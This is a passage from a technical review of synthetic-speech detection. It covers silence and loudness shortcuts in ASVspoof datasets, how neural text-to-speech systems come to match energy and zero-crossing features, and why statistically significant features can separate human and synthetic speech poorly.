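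The small effect of peak scaling does not show that raw energy is reliable, because Rubio and colleagues scaled all input recordings to a common peak, which left their detector little access to the original loudness. When they also trained the RawBoost version on ASVspoof 5 data, strong added noise raised its detection cost about 51-fold, compared with 6-fold without that data. They connect this to the larger power differences in the added training data.

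Added silence and higher volume also made a recent detector mistake genuine speech for synthetic speech. In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) built an audio language model, which takes a recording and a question and answers in text, and tested it on 4,000 recordings from each of several datasets. Adding half a second of digital silence made the model label 12.4% of genuine ASVspoof 5 recordings as synthetic, and raising the volume by 10 decibels, which multiplies the energy by ten, made it mislabel 15.6%. The loudest samples then exceeded the largest value that the format can store and were cut off there, so the volume result reflects distortion as well as loudness.

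Xiao and Dang reduced the two figures to 4.0% and 8.4% by applying the same processing to human and synthetic recordings during training. Training the model to name the processing in its answers brought no consistent further improvement. They also report that the average EER on four unaltered test sets fell from 2.6% to 1.8%, while on noisy and compressed recordings it rose slightly, from 6.2% to 6.6%. Unlike the version that Rubio and colleagues trained with trimmed pauses, this detector relied less on the shortcut without losing accuracy on clean recordings.

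In ASVspoof 2019, longer silence suggests a human speaker, whereas the early version of VeriSpoof treated added digital silence as a sign of synthesis. "Silence" can mean several seconds of faint room noise or a run of exact zeros, and whether a detector associates it with human or synthetic speech depends on the recordings used to train it.

A detector can also include a control for this problem. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes a set of small detectors, each for a different kind of artefact, plus a control that uses only the lengths of silences. On the 2019 data, the control gave very strong evidence against the combination of Tacotron 2 and a neural vocoder, for which the other detectors found only weak evidence. Such a gap is a sign that a low error rate may come from the dataset's pauses.

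### Training on one voice to avoid the confound

Choosing training data carefully can prevent much of the problem. In 2011, Shirali-Shahreza and colleagues kept background noise from becoming a cue by training their classifier only on the Blizzard Challenge recordings, in which the 18 synthesisers and the human speaker have the same voice.

They also made this choice because synthesisers built from different voices differ so much that a classifier might learn to distinguish between the systems rather than between synthetic and human speech.

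The researchers computed mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a short list of numbers that describes the shape of the spectrum in each frame. These features are less sensitive to loudness than energy or amplitude. The calculation takes the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, so a change in volume adds the same amount to every logarithm and affects only the coefficient for overall level. A microphone that boosts some frequencies adds a nearly constant amount to each coefficient, and subtracting the coefficient's average removes most of this effect. The researchers normalised the coefficients' averages and spreads partly to reduce the microphone's influence.

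The study took these features only around the joins between speech sounds, so silence at the ends of a recording should have had little influence. The classifier judged each join separately, and a recording's score was the share of its joins judged human. With a threshold of 35% to 40% for this score, accuracy was about 80%, both on unseen synthesisers and on a collection of more than 44,000 recordings that over 1,000 volunteers made with their own microphones.

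The volunteers made this a demanding test because the classifier had learned from a single human voice in clean conditions. The 2010 CAPTCHA did better against its own synthesiser, but differences in recording conditions are a much less likely explanation for the 80%. File preparation could still have differed, since each team in the speech synthesis contest produced its own files and could have set its own level.

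### Can silence be legitimate evidence?

Silence and background noise are arguably legitimate cues for detecting synthetic speech. Human recordings contain breathing, swallowing, lip sounds and the hum of the room, and if a synthesiser cannot imitate these sounds, a detector is right to use their absence. Müller and colleagues accept this argument for the content of the silence, but not for its length. They argue that a dataset may include silence as long as its length is similar in human and synthetic recordings.

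Zhang and colleagues found that the content of pauses differs between real and synthetic speech. When systems using WORLD, a vocoder based on a model of the human voice, generated speech from text, the pauses lacked the background noise of real recordings. When WORLD converted an existing recording, noise and breathing remained, but sounds such as the lips touching were missing. This counts against Rubio and colleagues' assumption that pauses contain hardly any genuine traces of synthesis, and some of what their test treats as a shortcut may be evidence of the vocoder.

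The objection can be tested by giving detectors only part of the recording. Zhang and colleagues trained three detectors in three ways on the 2019 data. In one, they blanked out the speech and left only the silences. In another, they replaced the silences with zeros, which keeps their length and position but removes their content. In the last, they left the recordings unchanged. The EERs on the test set were:

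| Detector | Only silence left | Content of silence removed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet (spectrogram) | 6.2% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| LCNN (cepstral features) | 18.5% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| AASIST (raw waveform) | 11.2% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

All three detectors could recognise much synthetic speech from silence alone. For speech made from text, the length of the silences could explain this. Converted speech has about the same share of silence as human speech, so the content of the silences must have helped. Not every detector can use this evidence, however. With silence only, SENet had EERs of 6% to 20% on the three conversion systems, while LCNN had 38% to 42%.

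Evidence of synthesis should also be useful for detecting synthetic speech in recordings from other sources. Zhang and colleagues applied the detectors trained on the 2019 data to the ASVspoof 2015 test set and to the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake data, which contains more than 100 synthesis methods and several kinds of compression.

| Detector | 2015, unchanged | 2015, content of silence removed | 2021 deepfake, unchanged | 2021 deepfake, content of silence removed |
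|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 45.1% | 13.2% | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| LCNN | 15.1% | 14.4% | 22.5% | 20.4% |
| AASIST | 2.0% | 2.0% | 16.9% | 16.1% |

Removing the content helped or made practically no difference in every case. SENet, which had benefited most from the content on the 2019 data, performed close to chance on the 2015 data until it was removed. The detectors had therefore learned patterns in silence that were largely specific to the dataset.

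Elabid and Arar got more mixed results on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures from public sources. At three of WavLM's 12 layers, training on recordings with the silence trimmed lowered the error even when the test recordings still had their silence. At three other layers, trimming the test recordings lowered the error only if the training recordings had also been trimmed. Neither pattern suggests that a detector learns much from the silence in the 2019 data that is useful on internet recordings.

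The noise floor can still help when the recording conditions are known. King mentions an entry to a 2022 detection challenge that used rules to look for digital silence and empty frequency bands. King expects such features to work in narrow cases and to help explain a decision, but to be easy to defeat. Processing after synthesis can remove differences in loudness, pauses and background noise, and some synthesisers already learn the energy of human speech during training.

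## Why modern text-to-speech reproduces these features

A detector built on energy, average amplitude and zero-crossing rate works only if synthetic speech differs from human speech in strength or in the balance between low and high frequencies. Older synthesisers produced such differences in individual frames, though most were too small to change the feature values for a whole recording. Systems that learn from the spectra of human speech produce fewer of them, because a frame's spectrum determines its energy exactly and its zero-crossing rate approximately.

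### Frame-level faults of older synthesisers

Concatenative synthesis can join units from different sentences, so the pitch, loudness and shape of the spectrum can jump at the join. If the two waveforms do not line up, the listener hears a click. A jump in loudness shows up in frame energy, and a click can add a few zero crossings. Natural speech also contains many sudden changes, such as the burst of a "t", so a jump alone is weak evidence of synthesis.

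Joins also affect few frames. Suppose a three-second sentence has 30 joins and is divided into 20-millisecond frames that overlap by half. Each join then lies in two of the 299 frames. If each join adds two crossings to both of its frames, the total across all frames rises by 120, which is less than 1% of the 17,940 crossings there would be at 60 per frame. A detector that looks only at the joins, like the one from Toronto, has a much better chance of finding them.

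Statistical parametric synthesis had the opposite fault, since its contours were too smooth. Let *Y* be the log energy of a frame and *X* everything the model knows about that frame, such as the sound, its neighbours and its place in the sentence. The variance of *Y* in natural speech has two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y*|*X*]) + E[Var(*Y*|*X*)]

The first part is the variation that *X* explains, and the second is the variation that remains when *X* is fixed. A model that always outputs the average for a given *X* keeps the first part and loses the second. Pitch and every spectral parameter lose variation in the same way, which is why these voices sounded flat and muffled.

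Tomoki Toda and Keiichi Tokuda proposed a correction in 2005. The global variance of a parameter is its variance over a whole sentence:

*v* = (1/*T*) Σ (*c*ₜ − *c̄*)²

Here *c*ₜ is the value in frame *t*, *c̄* is the sentence average and *T* is the number of frames. Their system learned which values of *v* occur in natural speech, and it then chose the contour that maximised

ω log *P*(contour) + log *P*(*v*)

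The first term, weighted by ω, favours the smooth contour that is most likely under the model. The second penalises contours with too little variation, which stretches the curve away from its average. This restores a natural amount of variation but not the lost detail, because the peaks stay roughly where they were in the average contour.

Over-smoothing has little effect on the spread of frame energies. If 50% of a recording's frames are voiced, 20% unvoiced and 30% silent, the differences between the mean log energies that Atal and Rabiner measured for these classes give a standard deviation of 17.9 dB. If frames also vary with a standard deviation of 6 dB within each class, the total is 18.9 dB. A model that gave every frame the mean energy of its class would therefore keep 95% of the natural spread.

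Mean energy would change more. When log energies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 dB, the mean energy is about 2.6 times the energy that corresponds to the average log. A model that predicts the average log energy therefore produces speech whose mean energy is about 4 dB too low, unless the software rescales the file. In the 2010 CAPTCHA, high mean energy counted as a sign of synthesis, so this error would have made a synthetic voice look more human.

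### FastSpeech 2's energy predictor

Some neural systems were designed to reproduce frame energy. The same text can be spoken with different pitch, timing and loudness, so text alone does not determine which version a model should produce. *FastSpeech 2* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by also giving the model pitch, timing and loudness information during training.

Their system computes the energy of each frame of a human recording as

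√(Σ |*S*(*k*)|²)

where *S*(*k*) is the frame's spectrum. By Parseval's theorem, this equals √(*N* × *E*), the square root of the short-time energy multiplied by the number of samples. For the eight-sample frame worked out by hand earlier, it is √552, or about 23.5.

During training, the system rounds the energy measured from a recording to one of 256 levels, turns the level into a vector and adds it to its internal representation of the text. A decoder then produces the mel spectrogram. A small network also learns to predict the energy from the text by minimising the squared error. When the system speaks a new sentence, it has no recording to measure, so it uses the predicted energy. It has separate predictors for duration and pitch.

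To check the result, Ren and colleagues compared the energy of synthetic and human frames. They used the durations from the human recordings so that the frames lined up.

| System | Mean absolute error of frame energy |
|---|---|
| FastSpeech (no energy predictor) | 0.142 |
| FastSpeech 2 | 0.131 |
| FastSpeech 2s (generates the waveform directly) | 0.133 |

The energy error fell by only 8% from FastSpeech, which learned only from spectrograms, to FastSpeech 2. The paper gives neither a unit nor the natural spread of the values, so the table does not show whether 0.131 is small. Removing the energy input from FastSpeech 2 lowered listeners' ratings by only 0.04 points in a direct comparison, while removing pitch lowered them by 0.245 points. The model apparently learns most of the energy contour from the spectrogram, and the predictor refines it.

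Later systems also predict energy. *JETS* (Lim, Jung and Kim, 2022) predicts one average energy per speech sound instead of one per frame. *RephraseTTS* (Matiyali, Shrivastava and Sharma, 2025), which inserts new words into an existing recording, uses a similar predictor.

### Spectral and adversarial losses

A neural vocoder learns from a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the human recording and that training reduces step by step. Comparing the two waveforms sample by sample works badly, because a tiny shift in time makes two recordings that sound identical differ at almost every sample. Vocoder developers therefore compare spectra. The multi-resolution loss that FastSpeech 2s adopted from a vocoder called Parallel WaveGAN has two parts:

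‖ |*S*| − |*Ŝ*| ‖ / ‖ |*S*| ‖  and  the average of | log|*S*| − log|*Ŝ*| |

Here |*S*| and |*Ŝ*| are the spectral magnitudes of all frames of the human and synthetic recordings, respectively, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The first part is most sensitive to strong components, such as the low harmonics of a vowel. The second depends on the ratio between the two magnitudes, so weak sounds count as much as strong ones.

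The loss repeats this comparison with several frame lengths. Long frames separate neighbouring frequencies well but blur events in time, and short frames do the reverse. A vocoder trained to match spectra at only one frame length could match them and still produce audible errors.

Spectral losses alone leave some artefacts. Matiyali and colleagues found that a model trained only on the absolute error of the mel spectrogram was highly intelligible and matched the speaker's style, but still sounded robotic. They added an adversarial loss, which comes from a second network, the discriminator. In the common least-squares version, training pushes the discriminator's output *D* towards 1 for human speech and towards 0 for synthetic speech. The synthesiser minimises

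(*D*(synthetic speech) − 1)²

so its loss falls as the discriminator mistakes its output for human speech. The two networks train in alternation.

A discriminator is trained to detect synthetic speech. If synthetic frames were consistently too loud or had too many zero crossings, it could learn to use that difference, and the synthesiser's training would then reduce it. Lim and colleagues combined an adversarial loss with a mel-spectrogram loss and trained an energy predictor jointly with the HiFi-GAN vocoder. Listeners rated the naturalness of the synthetic speech 4.02 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for human recordings, a gap within the margin of error.

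The discriminator usually processes only short segments of speech. In the system by Lim and colleagues, each training segment had 64 spectrogram frames, or about 0.74 seconds. Such a discriminator largely cannot evaluate the length of a sentence's opening silence or the total energy of a long recording.

### Why a matching spectrum fixes the features

Suppose a synthetic frame has exactly the same spectral magnitudes |*S*(*k*)| as a human one. Parseval's theorem then gives both frames the same energy.

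The magnitudes also determine how strongly neighbouring samples are correlated:

*r* = Σ *s*(*n*) *s*(*n* − 1) = (1/*N*) Σ |*S*(*k*)|² cos(2π*k*/*N*)

In this sum, the last sample of the frame counts as the neighbour of the first. The Hamming window reduces both samples to 8% of their size, so their product adds little to the sum. Dividing *r* by the energy gives the correlation ρ, and arccos(ρ)/π estimates the share of neighbouring samples with opposite signs. In the eight-sample frame, *r* is 45 and the energy is 69, so ρ is 0.65. The formula predicts 2.2 crossings, and the frame has 2.

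For average amplitude, the magnitudes give limits instead of a value. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that

√*E* ≤ *M* ≤ √(*N* × *E*)

In the same frame, the amplitude sum is 21, between the limits of 8.3 and 23.5. Ordinary sounds such as tones and noise stay near the upper limit, so frames with equal energy usually have similar amplitude sums.

A spectrum also has phases, which describe how its component waves line up in time. The magnitudes don't determine the phases. This can cause problems, as with two four-sample frames whose spectral magnitudes are all 2.

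| Frame | Energy | Amplitude sum | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The two frames necessarily have the same energy, but their amplitude sums differ by a factor of two. In the first frame, all the component waves peak together and form a click. In the second, their peaks are spread out, and the amplitude sum reaches its upper limit of √(4 × 4) = 4.

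Real vocoders have less freedom than this example suggests, because their training compares many overlapping frames. Changing the phases in one frame would usually change the magnitudes in the frames that overlap it. Under mild conditions, such as having no long runs of exact zeros in the waveform, the magnitudes of heavily overlapping frames determine the whole waveform except for its overall sign. Flipping the sign does not change the waveform's energy or amplitude or, in practice, its zero-crossing rate.

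No synthesiser matches spectra exactly, and spectral errors affect some features more than others. If every magnitude is within 10% of its target, the energy is within about 1 dB, which is small compared with the 27 dB difference between voiced and unvoiced speech. The zero-crossing rate can change more because it depends on the balance between low and high frequencies. For example, the mix of rumble and hiss described earlier averages 80 crossings per frame. If a synthesiser made the rumble 10% too weak and the hiss 10% too strong, the energy would fall by 8%, but the expected crossings would rise to 92.

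Mel spectrograms make such errors more likely at high frequencies, where their bands are wider. A system trained on a mel spectrogram therefore has coarser targets for sounds such as "s" than for vowels.

### When the average matches and the distribution does not

The derivation compares a synthetic frame with the human frame it imitates. When the synthesiser generates a new sentence, it has no human frame to imitate, and many loudness and pitch contours are plausible. A predictor trained with squared error outputs the average of these contours, which is flattened like the output of older parametric systems.

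Pitch shows the effect clearly. Ren and colleagues measured a pitch standard deviation of 54.4 in human speech, 44.1 in speech from Tacotron 2 and 40.8 in speech from Transformer TTS, another neural system. FastSpeech 2 reached 54.1, but only because its predictor worked on a transformed version of the pitch contour. With a plain squared-error predictor, the value fell to 42.3. Ren and colleagues used the plain method for energy because energy varied less than pitch in their data and the transformation brought no gain.

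*VarianceFlow* (Lee, Yang and Jung, 2023) replaced the squared error with a normalizing flow, a model that learns a whole distribution by converting it step by step into a simple bell curve. The system generates speech by drawing random values from the bell curve and passing them directly to the decoder, which has learned to turn such values into pitch and energy. In a listening test with five raters, VarianceFlow scored 4.19 out of 5 with frame-by-frame values, and FastSpeech 2 scored 3.66. With one average value per speech sound, the scores were closer, at 4.04 and 3.92. This fits the view that squared error works worst for fine variation.

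However, the test measured quality, not the distribution of energy. Lee and colleagues also drew their random values from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.333 instead of the 1 used in training, so their generated contours still varied less around the typical value than the model had learned.

Spectral measurements can also have the right typical value but the wrong distribution. *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features* (2026) compares the spectral centroid, the average frequency weighted by energy, of "r" sounds at the end of syllables. Among human speakers, the distribution had several peaks and a longer tail towards high frequencies, consistent with regional accents that pronounce this sound differently. The synthetic values had a different distribution. A detector would need many values to use this difference, because any single centroid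 may occur in both groups.

### Energy and zero crossings in current systems

Developers of cloning systems often report how closely their output's energy matches a human recording of the same sentence. *Rhythm-TTS* (2025) gives an energy error of 0.006 for its own system and 0.014 for F5-TTS when both clone from a three-second clip. *OZSpeech* (2025) reports 0.01 to 0.02 for F5-TTS, depending on the length of the clip. These errors cannot show whether the speech would pass as human, because a person reading the sentence twice would not repeat every frame's energy either.

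*An evaluation study of consonants in synthetic speech* (Bhyravajjula, Pandey and Tang, 2026) compared human speech more directly with the output of 11 synthesisers, including the cloning systems CosyVoice 2, FishSpeech and Qwen3-TTS. The human recordings came from 30 speakers in the VCTK collection and the single speaker in LJSpeech. The synthesisers read the same sentences as the people, and software marked where each consonant began and ended. The features measured included root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, which rises and falls with energy.

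Within one speaker and one system, RMS differed significantly in 64% of the tests on fricatives, stops such as "t", and affricates such as "ch". The average effect was modest. It corresponds to a chance of about 65% that the consonant with the higher RMS comes from whichever group is typically louder, where 50% would mean no difference. Across all speakers and systems, even this advantage disappeared:

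| Fricatives compared | Chance that RMS ranks a random pair correctly |
|---|---|
| Synthetic and human, LJSpeech | 51% |
| Synthetic and human, VCTK | 48% |
| Human LJSpeech and human VCTK | 64% |

RMS therefore separated two collections of human recordings better than it separated synthetic from human speech. The researchers did not equalise loudness, so the RMS differences partly reflect recording level. They also boosted high frequencies and removed those below 200 Hz before measuring, so their RMS is not quite the same as the energy that the 2010 detector used.

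The effect vanishes when the systems are pooled partly because they differ from human speech in opposite directions. Bhyravajjula, Tang and Pandey (2026), in *Spectral Boundary Failures in Voiceless Obstruents Across Modern Neural TTS Architectures*, examined eight systems trained on LJSpeech. Voiced consonants nearly matched human speech. Among voiceless fricatives after a vowel, those from FastSpeech 2 and a related system, DiffGAN-TTS, were too loud, while those from PFlowTTS were too quiet. The researchers suspect that FastSpeech 2's energy predictor makes its fricatives too loud, because it works adequately for voiced sounds but overestimates the energy of noisy ones. If they are right, the predictor, which Ren and colleagues added to make energy more accurate, also introduced a small error.

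Such errors barely affect the energy of a recording, because unvoiced frames contribute little to it. Doubling the energy of every unvoiced frame would raise the amplitude sum by less than 1%.

The zero-crossing rate gives unvoiced sounds far more weight than energy or amplitude does. At the crossing rates Atal and Rabiner measured, unvoiced sounds that fill 30% of speech frames would contribute more than 60% of all crossings. A uniform error in loudness does not change the count, but an error in the spectrum does, and Bhyravajjula and colleagues found such errors in the voiceless fricatives of all eight systems. The zero-crossing rate is therefore the most likely of the three features to retain some trace of synthesis.

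Neither study of consonants measured zero-crossing rate, and none of the other recent evaluations discussed here directly compares the rate in current systems with that in human speech. *Beyond Prompt Adherence* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) measured RMS energy and zero-crossing rate in three current systems, but compared each system only with its own neutral output.

Large test sets can also make small differences look important. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) tested 36 features on about 25,000 clips, and 33 differed significantly between human and synthetic speech. The difference was large for only four features, all related to the resonances of the vocal tract, and for none of the seven prosodic features.

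In their work for ImageCLEF, Kim and colleagues measured how a coefficient that roughly follows a frame's log energy changes over time. The average change was −0.47 in human recordings and +1.06 in F5-TTS output. Frame-to-frame changes add up to the difference between the end and the beginning of a clip, so their average over the whole clip depends mainly on its two ends. The difference in sign may therefore come from how the files start and stop rather than from the speech. Kim and colleagues checked it only for F5-TTS and call it preliminary.

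### Loudness, pauses and the sound of the room

Even when synthetic speech matches the spectrum of real speech, its loudness and pause lengths can differ, because they also depend on how developers prepare the training recordings and the output files. Ahmad and colleagues describe synthetic speech as typically more uniform in level than real recordings.

Users can also change loudness with a written instruction. Zhou and Wu generated 5,940 clips with CosyVoice 3, VoxCPM2 and Fish-Speech-S2, using six reference speakers and ten texts, and asked for qualities such as a "deep", "bright" or "rough" voice. Asking VoxCPM2 for a deep voice lowered the RMS energy as well as the pitch. In some systems, even a meaningless instruction shifted several measurements. The zero-crossing rate was harder to control this way. Zhou and Wu expected "rough" to raise it, along with a related measure of noisiness,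 but only 44% to 54% of the clips moved in that direction, about what chance would give. An attacker can change the energy more reliably with the volume control.

Voice cloning makes loudness and background noise even less useful as evidence, because a system can copy them from the reference clip. F5-TTS learns by filling in a missing stretch of a recording from the text and the sound around the gap. The missing part was recorded with the same microphone, in the same room and at the same distance as the rest, so the best prediction matches the surrounding loudness and noise. Matiyali and colleagues designed one part of RephraseTTS to explicitly extract the speaker's timbre, the background noise and other traces of the recording environment from the surrounding audio and add them to the representation of the text.

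For a detector that uses the three features, the choice of reference clip can matter more than the method of synthesis. A clip recorded with a user's microphone can give the cloned speech a plausible volume and fill its pauses with ordinary room noise, which can bring their zero-crossing rate close to that of pauses in human recordings. A studio clip may produce very quiet pauses, and a clip from a telephone call lacks high frequencies, which lowers the zero-crossing rate of sounds such as "s".

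The copying is imperfect. On the ten speakers that both groups of systems imitated, Bhyravajjula and colleagues found that fricatives, stops and affricates from the three cloning systems differed significantly from human speech in 39% of tests, compared with 58% for conventional systems trained on the collection those speakers came from. For nasals such as "m" and approximants such as "l", the cloning systems did worse, differing in 50% of tests compared with 38% for the conventional systems. The tests cover spectrum and duration as well as loudness, so they do not show how well the systems copied the recording level in particular.

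## Larger hand-crafted feature sets and detectors that learn their own features

Synthetic speech that matches human speech in energy, average amplitude and zero-crossing rate can still differ in other ways, such as in how its pitch varies or in the spectrum of its fricatives. A detector can look for these differences with a larger set of hand-crafted features, or with a neural network that learns its own features from recordings.

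### Thirty features on the Fake-or-Real dataset

Ahmad and colleagues tried the longer list on Fake-or-Real, a public dataset from 2019. Its human speech comes from three older speech collections and its synthetic speech from systems of that period, such as WaveNet, so it includes no speech from current cloning systems. The paper gives a total of 31,138 clips, half of them synthetic. A fifth of the clips formed the test set, whose speakers do not appear in the training set.

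For each two-second clip, the researchers measured pitch, timing, energy and the shape of the spectrum, and summarised the frame values by their mean, spread and range. They also measured jitter and shimmer, which describe how much the length and strength of vocal-fold cycles vary from one to the next. The features included RMS energy but not the zero-crossing rate. The researchers dropped features, such as shimmer, whose averages did not differ significantly between human and synthetic clips, which left 29 or 30.

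They trained several classifiers on these features, once with the original clips and once with clips that had been played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded.

| Classifier | Accuracy, original clips | EER, original clips | EER, re-recorded clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 69.6% | 30.4% | 30.2% |
| Logistic regression | 75.3% | 24.7% | 24.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 75.5% | 24.5% | 24.2% |
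| Gaussian mixture model | 78.3% | 21.7% | 19.5% |
| Support vector machine with radial basis function | 92.7% | 7.3% | 6.6% |

Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine compare a weighted sum of a clip's features with a threshold, as the 2010 CAPTCHA did. They used ten times as many features as the CAPTCHA but still misclassified one clip in four. The CAPTCHA's 97% detection rate came from a much narrower test, with a single synthesiser.

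In a weighted sum, increasing a feature always moves the score in the same direction. Suppose half the human clips had a pitch spread of 10 Hz, the other half 60 Hz, and every synthetic clip 35 Hz. One threshold on this feature could classify at most 75% of the clips correctly, even though the human and synthetic values do not overlap.

The radial basis function removes this restriction by comparing each new clip with the training clips. Its score is

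*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ αᵢ *y*ᵢ exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²)

Here *x* lists the new clip's feature values and *x*ᵢ lists those of training clip *i*. The label *y*ᵢ is +1 for a synthetic training clip and −1 for a human one. Training determines the weights αᵢ and the constant *b*. The exponential is 1 if the two clips have identical features and falls towards 0 as their features become more different. A clip therefore gets a high score if it resembles synthetic training clips more than human ones.

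The same property limits the classifier on unfamiliar speech. Ahmad and colleagues rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, and their setting makes γ about 1/30. A training clip that differs from the new clip by one standard deviation in every feature then counts for 37% of its full weight, and one that differs by two standard deviations counts for 2%. If a new synthesiser or microphone moves a clip far from all the training clips, the sum shrinks towards zero and the decision depends on the constant *b*.

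The 93% accuracy therefore shows that the human and synthetic clips in this dataset lie in different regions, but not where another synthesiser's clips would lie. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their best classifier may exploit peculiarities of this dataset, and they suggest that the less accurate linear models may capture more lasting differences. They did not test any of the classifiers on other datasets.

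Some of the differences they found may come from the recordings. Human clips had a higher spectral centroid, which the researchers attribute partly to microphone noise. A detector could use that noise as a shortcut. Re-recording all clips through a loudspeaker filled digital silence with room noise in both groups, and the error did not rise, which is evidence against the simplest shortcuts. But re-recording does not restore high frequencies that a clip never contained, and the researchers note that it may have added new differences between the groups.

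### Statistical significance and useful separation

Ahmad and colleagues used a significance test to select features, which checks whether a difference between two averages is likely to be more than chance. With enough clips, even a small difference can pass the test, so a selected feature may still be nearly useless for judging a single clip.

The zero-crossing rate is an example. Bird and Lotfi (2023), in *Real-Time Detection of AI-Generated Speech for DeepFake Voice Conversion*, collected speeches by eight public figures and used software to convert each speaker's voice into those of the other seven. They computed 26 features for every second of audio. The zero-crossing rate, given here as crossings per sample, was higher in the converted speech:

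| | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Converted speech | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The test gave a *p*-value of 2.65 × 10⁻⁶⁵, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. But the gap between the means is smaller than the spread within either group.

A more useful number is the chance that a randomly chosen converted clip has a higher value than a randomly chosen human one. If both groups follow bell curves, the difference between two such clips does too. Its mean is the difference between the group means, and its variance is the sum of the group variances. The chance that the difference is positive is

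*P* = Φ((μ₂ − μ₁)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of human speech, μ₂ and σ₂ are those of converted speech, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The printed values give 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 and *P* = 66%.

This estimate is too high because the means are rounded to two digits. Means of 0.064 and 0.076 would look the same in the table, although they are only 0.012 apart. The *t*-statistic from the significance test gives a more exact answer. For two groups of *n* clips each, its size is

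*t* = (μ₂ − μ₁)/√((σ₁² + σ₂²)/*n*)

so dividing *t* by √*n* gives the ratio inside Φ. Bird and Lotfi do not state *n*, but it follows from the second cepstral coefficient, a measure of spectral shape that they print with more digits. Its means and spreads give a ratio of 0.554, and its *t* is 42.5, so *n* is about (42.5/0.554)², or 5,900. For the zero-crossing rate, *t* is 17.17, the ratio is 0.224 and *P* is 59%.

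The zero-crossing rate thus ranks a random pair correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Used alone with a threshold, it would have an EER of about 44%. RMS energy ranks a pair correctly only 54% of the time, although its *p*-value is also tiny, about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Keeping the difference in zero-crossing rate the same and changing only the number of clips shows why the *p*-value is misleading here:

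| Clips in each group | *t* | *p*-value | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 59% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | about 10⁻¹² | 59% |
| 5,900 | 17.2 | about 10⁻⁶⁵ | 59% |

The chance of ranking a pair correctly equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which many detector papers report alongside the EER. On Fake-or-Real, the AUC was about 0.83 for logistic regression and 0.98 for the best support vector machine.

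Even the direction of such differences varies between datasets. Converted speech had a higher spectral centroid than human speech in Bird and Lotfi's data (2,897 Hz compared with 2,541 Hz), but synthetic speech had the lower centroid in Fake-or-Real. The zero-crossing rate usually rises with the centroid, so the 2010 CAPTCHA's rule that a high rate suggests a bot would probably have been backwards on Fake-or-Real.

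Combining features raised accuracy on Bird and Lotfi's dataset from 69.8% with the best single feature to 99.3% with all 26. The higher figure came from XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

Two details of the experiment make this figure hard to apply elsewhere. The researchers split the clips into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine, but they do not say whether they kept all the seconds of one speech in the same part. A classifier may therefore have trained on the seconds just before and after a test clip. To make the fakes, they used software to separate the voice from the background noise, converted the voice and put the original background back. The human clips did not go through these steps, so a classifier could have learned to recognise the separation software.

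### Cepstral features

Before large pretrained networks became common, many detectors relied on cepstral coefficients, the measure of spectral shape that the Toronto detector used. The program divides the spectrum into *M* frequency bands, takes the logarithm of the energy *E*ₘ in each band and computes

*c*ₖ = Σ log *E*ₘ cos(π*k*(*m* − ½)/*M*)

The sum runs over the bands, from *m* = 1 to *M*. For *k* = 0, every cosine is 1, so *c*₀ is the sum of the logarithms and measures the overall level. The coefficient *c*₁ is positive if the low bands are stronger and negative if the high bands are. Coefficients with larger *k* describe finer detail.

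These coefficients can separate spectra that look identical to energy and zero-crossing rate. Take two frames with four bands each and invented log energies:

| Power mostly in | Log energies | *c*₀ | *c*₁ | *c*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The middle bands | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 10 | 0 | −4.2 |
| The lowest and highest bands | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 10 | 0 | 4.2 |

The frames have the same total level and the same balance between low and high frequencies, but their *c*₂ values have opposite signs. The rough whistle and the mix of rumble and hiss described earlier differ in a similar way.

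A simple detector fits one Gaussian mixture model, a combination of several bell curves, to the cepstral coefficients of human speech and another to those of synthetic speech. It compares how probable a new recording is under each model. Such detectors have been official baselines in the ASVspoof challenges.

Richer features did not make these detectors reliable. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) lists results for a baseline that uses linear-frequency cepstral coefficients, which are computed from equally wide frequency bands instead of mel-scale bands. The baseline's EER was 8.1% on the 2019 test set of synthetic and converted speech, 19.3% on the 2021 set, where the speech had gone through telephone or internet connections, and 25.3% on the 2021 deepfake data, which cover many more synthesis methods.

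### Self-supervised speech models

A self-supervised speech model learns from unlabelled recordings. During training, the network typically has to predict or recognise short hidden stretches of speech from the surrounding sound. To do this well, it must learn how speech sounds are built and which ones tend to follow each other. Researchers can then reuse the network's internal values for other tasks, including detecting synthetic speech.

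XLS-R, a widely used example, learned from 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. For every 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds at 16 kHz, each of its 24 main layers outputs 1,024 numbers, which also depend on the surrounding speech. The 2010 detector reduced a stretch of the same length to three numbers calculated from that stretch alone. Beheshti and colleagues cite research showing that the early layers of such models mainly represent acoustic properties, the middle layers speech sounds and melody, and the late layers language.

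Developers often build a detector by training a small classifier on the outputs of a pretrained network, which they leave unchanged. Beheshti and colleagues trained a classifier with 1.34 million parameters on the outputs of four of their network's 24 layers, using the 25,380 recordings in the 2019 ASVspoof training set. They argue that an unchanged network works better on unfamiliar speech because its features do not depend on the particular synthesisers in the detector's training data.

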